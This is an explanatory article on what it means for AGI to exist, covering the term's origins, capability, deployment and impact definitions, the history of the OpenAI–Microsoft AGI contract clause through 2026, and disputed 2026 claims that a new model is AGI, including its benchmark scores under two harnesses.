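# When does AGI exist? Definitions based on deployed systems and aspirational uses of the term

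## What it can mean to say that AGI exists

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability, at about the human level or above. The name distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as filtering spam or spotting credit card fraud. People agree on little beyond this. They use the term for a machine that could do most human work, for a machine that already does it, for the economic upheaval that would follow, and for a distant goal that nobody has defined. Someone who says that AGI exists may mean any of these, and evidence that settles the question under one meaning can be irrelevant under another.

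### Where the term came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" has two separate origins. The earlier is *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared an arms race in which factories and weapons run without people, so that a country could build up its forces faster than its rivals could respond. The paper defines AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The systems need not be conscious, Gubrud wrote, as long as they "can be used to replace human brains" in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

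Gubrud's 1997 definition requires only that a system be "usable" for practical work, which is weaker than requiring that it be used. A country could meet the definition before its system had ever run a factory. This suits the paper's subject, because the rivals it describes strike early out of fear of what the other side could do.

The term used today comes from a book title. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on systems with broad, human-level abilities. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and that Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence" when asked for alternatives. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

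In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel said that a main goal of the name "AGI" had been to make it easier to attract money and volunteer collaborators. He also wanted to encourage such research more broadly. A workshop followed in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008. Goertzel kept the conferences open to every technical approach so that people who disagreed about methods could share a goal. Many attendees had kept their ambitions quiet because they feared what their colleagues would think.

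In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), George Musser calls AGI the "banner" of that small community. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to bring the field back to its original goal, after successes such as the chess computer Deep Blue had drawn attention to single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" that set the people supposedly doing meaningful work apart from everyone else. In both accounts, the term sorted researchers by what they hoped to build and did not provide a test for a machine.

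Pennachin and Goertzel described their goal as a program that solves a variety of problems in a variety of domains and controls itself, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. The policy researcher Helen Toner includes this definition in a 2026 essay that collects definitions of AGI. It describes a goal clearly enough, but it doesn't specify how many problems the program must solve or how anyone could check whether it has worries.

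### Capability, deployment, impact and aspiration

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three events that talk of AGI's arrival tends to run together:

- *Capability existence* is the first time that a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
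- *Operational deployment* is the point at which that ability is part of widely used products or workflows, before its broad effects appear.
- *Societal transformation onset* is the point at which AI begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and on a significant scale.

The gaps between these events can be long or short. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might help speed its own deployment. They therefore advise against assuming that future delays will be as long as past ones.

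A definition of AGI can be based on any of the three. A *capability definition* is met when a system can do the required tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a clear example. It requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in ten domains of thinking, such as reasoning, memory and perception, taken from a psychological theory of human abilities. Anyone can set the tasks by hand and mark the answers, so a system could get full marks without ever being deployed. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are defining "human-level AI" rather than "economy-level AI", and that their measure does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

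A *deployment definition* is met only when systems are in real use and doing the required work. Clean examples are hard to find. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the nearest one, the Economic Turing Test, which an AI agent passes if it performs a job and an employer ends up hiring it without the agent having revealed that it is an AI. Skill alone is not enough to pass, because an employer must also hire the agent. The test illustrates a deployment condition but is not a full definition of AGI, since being hired for one job falls far short of general ability at work across an economy.

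An *impact definition* is met only when AI has measurably changed the economy or society. The standard example is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. METR's *AGI* (2025), a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, also distinguishes definitions based on economic effect from those based on capability.

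The *aspirational use* names a goal, a mission or a coming era without stating a test, so it belongs to none of the three stages. Goertzel's early conferences used the term this way. A sentence such as "we are working towards AGI" can be sincere and informative, but unless the speaker adds a condition, no event would show that the goal had been reached.

Few published definitions require deployment outright. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions that are common in forecasting and in industry. As they word them, seven describe what systems can do, the eighth is transformative AI, and none requires real-world use. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions by what each counts as the achievement and finds five families, none based on adoption: task performance, the ability to substitute for workers, position on a scale of capability,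 a psychological profile, and efficiency at learning new skills. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind held that deployment should not be a criterion.

Deployment can also become relevant through ambiguous wording or the need for evidence. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans" at most economically valuable work. Sarma and colleagues read this as a description of what systems are capable of, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), insist that it describes "the state of the world" and that no laboratory could test for it. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition may require only that automation be feasible, but that feasibility is hard to establish without deployment. Someone who asks to see AI at work before believing in AGI may therefore hold a capability definition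 but distrust other kinds of evidence.

### One system, four dates

Suppose a company finishes a system in year 0 that can do everything accountants do. Accountancy here stands in for whatever range of work AGI ought to cover. In year 2, regulators approve the system for sale and the first client starts to use it. By year 6, half of all firms use it for their accounting. In year 9, the resulting productivity gain appears in national statistics.

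Four people give different dates for the arrival of AGI. An engineer at the company says year 0, because the system could do the work from then on and nothing in it changed afterwards. The first client says year 2, because the system hadn't done anyone's bookkeeping until then. An accountant who has had to change occupations says year 6. An economist who doesn't call anything a revolution until it shows up in the statistics says year 9. All four are right about the system, the regulators, the market and the statistics, and they would give the same account of events if they couldn't use the word "AGI".

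The client and the accountant both hold deployment definitions, but their dates are four years apart because "in use" needs a threshold, such as one customer, half of firms, or most of the work. RAND's operational deployment, with its "widely used" products, would fit the accountant's definition better. The engineer's date also depends on a threshold, for how well the system must do the books and how often it may fail, and the economist's depends on how large a gain counts.

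Small changes to the story would separate the dates in other ways. If regulators had refused approval, the engineer would still say year 0, and the other three would say that AGI had never come. If half of all firms had instead bought a weaker program that needs an accountant to check every page, sales would be just as high, but the deployment definition would remain unmet because the program would not be doing the required work. Enough of these weaker programs might still raise productivity, in which case the economist would announce AGI before the engineer had built it. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan think AI will probably transform the economy long before it is humanlike in every respect. The RAND stages come in a fixed order only for a single capability.

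The right date depends on what it is for. In year 0, hardly anyone outside the company can know what it has, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can firmly establish broad, real-world ability. By year 9 anyone can look it up, but that is far too late for a person who needed to prepare. Sarma and colleagues therefore tie different decisions to different stages. Safety and security measures should follow capability, since a dangerous ability can do harm before it spreads. Policy on jobs and schooling can follow the economic change, which leaves more time to watch and adjust.

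Real disputes usually involve facts as well as definitions. A fifth person might deny that the year-0 system could handle a messy audit at all, and agreeing on a definition could not settle that disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that even when people share a definition, have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data, they often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

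### A banner and a test

Leaving the details of AGI open helps when the term is used to rally people around a goal, because more of them can support it. It is a problem when the term is used as a test, because two honest judges may disagree wherever a detail is open. Aguilera Briones similarly divides definitions by the job they do. For coordination, a shared vocabulary is enough and vagueness is tolerable. Forecasters want a definition tied to a measurable trend. A definition that triggers protective action should apply early, even if it causes false alarms. One that settles public claims needs a rule that lets competent judges reach a verdict. Aguilera Briones considers a vague goal useless for this last job, because a system can't meaningfully pass a test that it couldn't have failed.

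For a long time the term "AGI" could serve all of these purposes because they did not yet conflict. Toner compares the concept to a cloud. From far away, people can point at the cloud to show a direction without knowing where its edges are. If machine abilities had risen evenly, systems might have met the various definitions at about the same time. But abilities rose unevenly, and today's best systems satisfy some definitions of AGI while falling well short of others. Using the term now tells a listener very little, like pointing at the cloud from inside it.

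Some speakers use "AGI" to name a future they hope for. One mistake is to treat this use as a test of whether AGI exists, with each listener supplying a threshold without saying so. Toner imagines three people who believe they are discussing the same thing. One means an existing model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a brain, consciousness included.

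The opposite mistake is to assume that once a system passes a particular test for AGI, everything people associated with the goal, from mass unemployment to abundance, has come or is about to. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that this is tempting because people care about AGI for its presumed impacts but have to define it by properties of the system, which are only loosely linked to those impacts. Passing the test is evidence about whatever the test measured, and conclusions about the economy need a separate argument.

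Both mistakes let interested parties define AGI to suit themselves. Aguilera Briones holds that the term spread as a "marketing and fundraising banner" before it had testable content, which rival parties then supplied to serve their own interests. This slightly oversimplifies the history, since Gubrud had written down three conditions in 1997, but Goertzel's own account of wanting money and collaborators supports part of it. The problem is worse when regulations or contracts use the term. Mitchell told Scientific American that varying definitions could change how governments' AI policies apply, and the computer scientist Pei Wang thought it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits them all. If the accounting company had promised an investor a share of its revenue "until AGI exists", the payments would end before the first sale under the engineer's reading, but continue until year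 9 under the economist's.

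## OpenAI's charter and its agreement with Microsoft, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI defined AGI in its charter, a statement of its mission and principles published in April 2018. The following year it used almost the same wording in a contract with Microsoft. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that came before AGI, so its rights depended on whether AGI had been reached. Over the next seven years the two companies added a profit figure to the definition, then agreed that an expert panel would check whether OpenAI had met it, and finally agreed on payments that would continue whether or not OpenAI reached AGI.

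### What the charter definition requires

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The word "outperform" can refer to what a system is able to do or to what it has actually done. One car can outrun another even while both are parked, but an investment fund has outperformed the market only if it earned more. Sarma and colleagues read the charter in the first sense, as defining AGI by capability. The second sense would define AGI by deployment, which is closer to Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

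The rest of the charter fits the capability reading better. OpenAI writes of "building" AGI and of any influence it may obtain "over AGI's deployment". The second phrase would be odd if a system had to be in use before it counted as AGI. OpenAI also expects AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI", so a large effect on society is not enough to show that AGI has arrived. In a court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". Even on the capability reading, it may be hard to establish that a system has this ability without deploying it.

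Other words in the definition are just as open to interpretation. "Humans" could mean average workers, competent professionals or the best people in each trade. The charter does not specify how to treat a system that does better work than a person but costs more. "Highly autonomous" does not limit how often someone may correct the system.

"Most" needs a unit, and the choice of unit can decide the answer. Suppose an economy has only three sectors:

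| Sector | Kinds of task | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Total weekly wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 60 | 200 | $20 | $4,000 |
| Care | 15 | 600 | $10 | $6,000 |
| Law | 25 | 200 | $100 | $20,000 |
| Whole economy | 100 | 1,000 | | $30,000 |

A system that outperforms people only at law covers 25% of the kinds of task, 20% of the hours and 67% of the wages, so it is AGI only if "most" refers to wages. A system that outperforms people only at repair is AGI only if "most" refers to kinds of task, and one that outperforms them only at care is AGI only if it refers to hours. A system that outperforms people at both repair and law covers 85% of the kinds of task and 80% of the wages, but people are still better at the work that fills 60% of the hours.

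Wages are also an unstable measure, because a successful system changes them. If the AI system for legal work goes on sale and the price of that work falls to $10 an hour, law will account for only $2,000 out of $12,000, or 17%. A judge who used current prices would have to rule that the system was no longer AGI, even though it could still do everything it could do before. A contract could prevent this by specifying which year's prices to use, but the charter specifies neither a unit nor a year.

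In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically apply once the rival was more likely than not to succeed within two years, though OpenAI left the details to individual agreements. Because this condition depends on a forecast, it could be met well before anyone had built AGI. The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would have to assess the rival's values and prospects itself, even though a favorable assessment would require it to stop competing.

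### A licence that would stop at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In the announcement, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the company needed a lot of money for computing power, but that building a product to earn it would mean changing its focus (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that licensing was meant to fund the work on AGI.

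Excluding AGI from the deal let OpenAI sell its earlier technology without selling AGI, the focus of its mission. According to techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI had already advised investors in an August 2018 term sheet to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

The announcement described AGI differently from the charter, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and could master more fields than any one human. This standard requires more skill and does not mention paid work. The contract, which remained private until it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit in 2026, used nearly the same definition as the charter. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the 36-page agreement as defining AGI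 as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The change from "systems" to "a system" could matter, because three specialised programs, one for each sector in the example above, might together meet the charter's definition without any one of them meeting the contract's.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the business, had the power to decide whether OpenAI had attained AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's explanation that once the six directors determined that it had, the system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". OpenAI's public account did not specify a test or the evidence the board would need. Microsoft's licence would have covered the new system unless the board decided it was AGI, in which case the system would have been reserved for the nonprofit's mission.

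Most of OpenAI's directors had no financial stake in the company, so in principle they could judge fairly whether it had reached AGI. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, so even these directors had a reason to avoid a declaration that would anger its main backer.

### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies made a new agreement, which they did not publish. The Information reported on it in December 2024, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces the key passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems had "the ability to generate" all the profits that its first investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which came to about $100 billion.

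The wording requires only that a system be able to generate the $100 billion in profits, so in principle a system could qualify before it had earned anything. Many people instead took it to mean that AGI would arrive when OpenAI had made $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that OpenAI was making a loss and expected no annual profit until 2029, and inferred that the threshold could be many years away. That follows only if the profits must already have been earned. In practice, though, a company that has never made a profit would struggle to convince a sceptical partner that its latest model could earn $100 billion.

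The figure is a poor measure of what a system can do, because profit also depends on costs and competitors. If several rivals released equally good systems, prices would fall, and a model that could have earned $100 billion as a monopoly might no longer be able to earn that much, even though its abilities hadn't changed. The reported wording also gives no time limit, so a product that made $2 billion a year would reach the total in fifty years. According to The Decoder, the profit test applied in addition to the charter's wording, which at least stops a narrow but lucrative program from counting as AGI.

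The number makes more sense as protection for investors. OpenAI had capped their returns, and the test prevented it from cutting them off by declaring AGI before it had a system that could earn enough to pay them in full. Evidence from the 2026 trial shows how such caps worked. California Insider reports that a Microsoft memo from January 2023 listed a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. From 2025 the target would rise by 20% a year, plus inflation adjustments, until OpenAI met it. Four 20% increases alone would bring it to about $191 billion. If the AGI test rose with the investors' entitlement, the same system could have qualified one year and fallen short a few years later.

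OpenAI still had to declare that it had reached AGI, but its evidence now had to include a projection of profits. This helped Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could no longer end Microsoft's licence by relying on the charter's wording alone. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which made declaring AGI before then less valuable to OpenAI.

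### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company in February 2024. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) argued that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked a California court to declare this and to make a similar ruling on Q*, a model that OpenAI was reportedly developing.

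Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI consisted mostly of exam results. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate school applicants, and 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. Musk also cited Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

This evidence is weak under the charter's definition. Passing the bar exam is part of becoming a lawyer, but clients pay lawyers for other things, and three exams cover very little of the economy under any of the three counts. The researchers' word "incomplete" also weakens the claim. Musk's lawyers explained AGI more loosely, as "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". GPT-4 comes much closer to that description, which has no threshold for how much work the machine must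 do or how well.

Musk's argument about who got to decide whether AGI had been achieved was stronger. By Musk's own account, the contract left that decision to OpenAI's board. The board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of its members then left. The complaint alleged that Altman chose their replacements with Microsoft's blessing and that the new members lacked the expertise to recognise AGI. It also alleged that they would have "every reason to delay", so that AGI, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, "will always be a day away". Another of Musk's complaints, republished by HackerNoon, states that the board had made no finding of AGI and that Microsoft therefore kept its rights.

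Musk made these allegations as a competitor. He also owned the AI company xAI, and a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have damaged OpenAI's most important partnership. But the weakness he described was real. The published terms left the decision to OpenAI's board alone, and did not specify what evidence was needed or require the board ever to consider the question.

By the time a case reached trial in a federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026, Musk's claims now centred on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Both sides kept returning to the term AGI, since that mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, but The Information reported that the term "eluded direct discussion". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

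The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that after a three-week trial the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, so they never had to interpret the definition. Their verdict was only advisory, according to Fortune (2026), but the court dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal. The trial made the 2019 contract public, but the court did not rule on whether GPT-4 or any other model was AGI, or on what "outperform" or "most" means.

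### The expert panel and the 2026 amendment

Meanwhile, the companies had changed the clause again. OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional for-profit company and needed Microsoft's approval. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* describes how AGI had become a source of friction between them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, preferred to judge AI by its effect on economic growth and did not want OpenAI to announce on its own that AGI had been reached.

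Under the agreement of October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) announced this without naming the panel's members or specifying a test, standard of proof or deadline. The public did not learn how the panel would apply whatever definition the contract then contained.

The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI. It acted only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so it could not have corrected an unjustified failure to make one. By then, however, OpenAI had good reasons to declare AGI. Verified AGI would end the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods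 and to models meant only for research or use inside OpenAI. Under these terms OpenAI would have wanted to declare AGI early, contrary to Musk's prediction that it would postpone AGI forever to please Microsoft.

The agreement limited what Microsoft could lose. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that came after AGI. It also owned about 27% of OpenAI's new company, worth about $135 billion, so it would recover part of any lost revenue share through the value of that stake.

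In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, which raised doubts about its relationship with Microsoft. The two companies said in a joint statement that the terms they had described the previous October were unchanged. Willison records that the statement specifically mentioned the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. Nobody had declared AGI, and there was no new evidence to assess. The statement reassured both companies' investors that the agreement was still in force.

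Two months later it didn't. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, under which its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI at all. What happened to the clause is visible only from a comparison with the previous terms:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
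| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not in the announcement |

Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. The payments and the exclusive rights no longer depended on AGI, and the product licence had not depended on it since October. Access to research methods may be an exception, because OpenAI did not say what happened to that term.

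After April, what each company owed no longer depended on whether AGI existed. A declaration of AGI would not end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft had given up its exclusivity whether or not AGI existed. Both companies gained from the change. OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider, and its payments to Microsoft were capped. Microsoft no longer risked losing those payments before 2030 because of a declaration. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share, 20% according to The Decoder, of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models.

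### Why the clause ended

One explanation is that AGI can't be made into a workable contract trigger. The companies had tried the charter's words, a profit threshold and a panel, but each still required a judgement that the contract did little to guide. The profit threshold replaced an argument about intelligence with one about future earnings. The experts on the panel might well have disagreed about whether to count tasks, hours or wages. With so much money at stake, the losing side would have had a strong reason to challenge the result.

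However, OpenAI never declared AGI, so the clause was never tested and the panel had nothing to verify. A vague term can work well enough in a contract if both sides trust whoever applies it, and the panel was a serious attempt to provide that trust. It lasted six months, and its removal is weak evidence about how it would have performed.

The other explanation, for which the evidence is more direct, is that the parties wanted commercial certainty for reasons that had little to do with defining AGI. According to The Decoder, which cites The Information, the immediate cause of the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products on Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft thought this might breach the Azure contract, and Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes themselves over several weeks. OpenAI's announcement refers to "flexibility, certainty" and "greater predictability", but companies tend to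 describe any new contract that way. The terms are better evidence. OpenAI gained access to other clouds, which it wanted immediately, and Microsoft secured its payments until a fixed date. In exchange for that access, OpenAI could give up a right to stop paying after AGI.

OpenAI was also giving AGI less prominence elsewhere. The day before the amendment, it published new principles. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), these go beyond fears of a future AGI and give more attention to the present than the 2018 charter did. They still refer to "other AGI efforts", so OpenAI had not dropped the goal. But a company that expects gradual change has less use for a contract whose terms change once AGI arrives.

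The two explanations overlap, because an undefined event is one source of commercial uncertainty. Businesses can plan for an event without knowing when it will happen, as long as it is well defined. A drug company may agree to pay its partner when a regulator approves a new medicine, and both can estimate the chances because they know what approval is and who grants it. OpenAI and Microsoft didn't know when AGI would come and had no public standard for recognising it, which probably made the clause harder to value and easier to trade away. The dispute over Amazon better explains why they dropped the clause in April 2026, only two months after confirming that it was unchanged.

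The clause might have had a better chance of working if the companies had defined AGI more exactly. They could have listed the jobs, chosen wages or hours as the unit, fixed a base year, and named the experts and the evidence they should see. That would have given them a usable condition, though perhaps one that few people outside the contract would have recognised as AGI. The $100 billion test had the same problem. It served the investors' purposes reasonably well, but a better profit forecast would have been a strange reason to announce that AGI had arrived.

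## The claims that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, four months after the company's payments to Microsoft stopped depending on AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought AGI was here. Within days, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Both were arrival claims, meaning public statements that AGI now exists, but neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The AGI Society, a group of researchers in the field, took this omission as the starting point for its report *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

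### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

Brockman's remarks at the briefing varied considerably in strength. The weakest, which Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, was "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". This is almost impossible to refute, since a feeling can be reasonable and still be wrong. Brockman also predicted that people who look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI began will settle on "about this time", and that "it might be about this model" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

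Greg Brockman went furthest when he gave his personal view, "I think we're there." He also invited readers to "decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) takes both quotations from the Washington Post.

When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this exchange from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

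These remarks are hard to reconcile. "I think we're there" can be true or false only if AGI has conditions that a system can meet, and a spiritual concept has none. Brockman's reply about the contract helps explain how he could say both, since his opinion about AGI no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

Brockman was less definite about the model in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which was recorded before the launch and published the day after it. He said OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, with Astra or with the next one, and recalled that the company had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise. The interviewer also asked whether AI systems that work better with fewer rules must end up beyond control. In his answer, Brockman used the phrase "AGI era" and called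 this the central problem of the new era, in which safety and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been harsher about the term shortly before the launch, when he told the podcast *Sources* that AGI was "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reports. Although he no longer treated AGI as a threshold, he still used the term as praise. At a preview of Astra for important customers, he said he expected it to be the first model to invent things "in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios (2026).

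His earlier usage had already drifted. In February 2023 he wrote on OpenAI's website of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The newsletter enlightenedspectator, which traces his definitions, compares this phrase with the older charter. The phrase omits the charter's reference to paid work and leaves unclear which humans the systems must surpass, and at what. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he described the company's aim as building "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", apparently attaching little importance to which term he used.

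Huang declared without qualification that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that he linked the announcement to the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors used for Astra and the 400,000 still to come. The number of processors describes what went into the model and is not direct evidence of what it can do. Huang had already made the same declaration earlier in the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he then cited the popularity of AI agents, which is evidence of use. If AGI had already arrived by then, it could not have arrived with Astra in September.

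### From a personal view to a company declaration

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not claim that AGI has arrived and uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. This was probably deliberate. When Stratechery's interviewer remarked on how matter-of-fact the announcement was, Brockman answered that the team spends a lot of time on how to present its work.

Much of the coverage lost the distinction between the president's opinion and the company's position. Fried's article for Axios reports that Brockman "personally believes" OpenAI has reached AGI and leaves the verdict on Astra to users, but its headline attributes the briefing's closing line to "OpenAI". Franzen's VentureBeat article, *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), went further in the text itself, describing Astra as a model that "the company says likely marks the onset" of AGI and then giving the charter's definition. A reader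 could easily conclude that OpenAI had announced a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which nobody at the briefing is reported to have said.

The Swedish site Realtid turned the opinion into a direct quotation from OpenAI. The headline of *OpenAI om sin nya modell* (Stenlund, 2026) quotes the company, in translation, as saying "We have entered the AGI era", but the article says only that AGI may have come considerably closer. The Guardian's headline, preserved in AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*, also attributed the claim to the company, though the article's opening sentence correctly attributed it to Brockman.

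A later article in The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, opens by stating that OpenAI "declared the AGI era" because of a benchmark score of 99.9%. Brockman celebrated that score online, but in Forlini's account of the briefing he connected the new era with "computer use", Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person does.

The AGI Society mistakenly attributes Brockman's sentence "For me personally, I do think we're there" to the Stratechery interview, where he was more guarded. StudioMeyer, a company that discussed the launch on its blog, places the sentence in the press briefing.

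The reports also used different thresholds for AGI. Franzen used the charter's wording, and The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans". Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that could do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people. The charter instead requires a system to do *most* of that work better than people.

The headline writers had some reason to write "OpenAI says", since Brockman co-founded OpenAI and was speaking as its president at its own event. The ambiguity also suited OpenAI, which got the headlines without committing to an AGI claim in its launch post. The next morning, the education writer Bauschard (2026) gave a more accurate summary in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, which began from the fact that OpenAI "did not officially declare that it had built AGI".

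### Two scores on one test

The most widely repeated evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test therefore counts the actions a player uses as well as the levels completed. About 500 members of the public played the games to provide a human standard.

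Astra has two scores because the foundation ran it with two harnesses, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The second, a "provider adapter", uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

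Using the standard harness is a bit like playing chess with no memory of the game except what fits on a notepad, while the adapter lets the player remember the game. Without the adapter, a player who takes bad notes will lose games they understood an hour earlier.

| Reasoning effort allowed | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
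| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning Astra is allowed strongly affects its score on the standard harness but barely affects it with the adapter. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scores 34 points higher than it does on the standard harness at maximum effort. Most of its failures on the standard harness therefore seem to come from losing track of its work, since it can solve nearly all the games when the software stores that work.

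Which score counts depends on whether AGI has to be a model alone or can include supporting software. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage the games on the standard harness, and Astra falls well short by that measure. But the charter uses the word "systems", which can include an adapter. The Next Web objects that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system" while OpenAI sells a model, though it acknowledges that any developer can use the same features. A customer could therefore assemble the same system.

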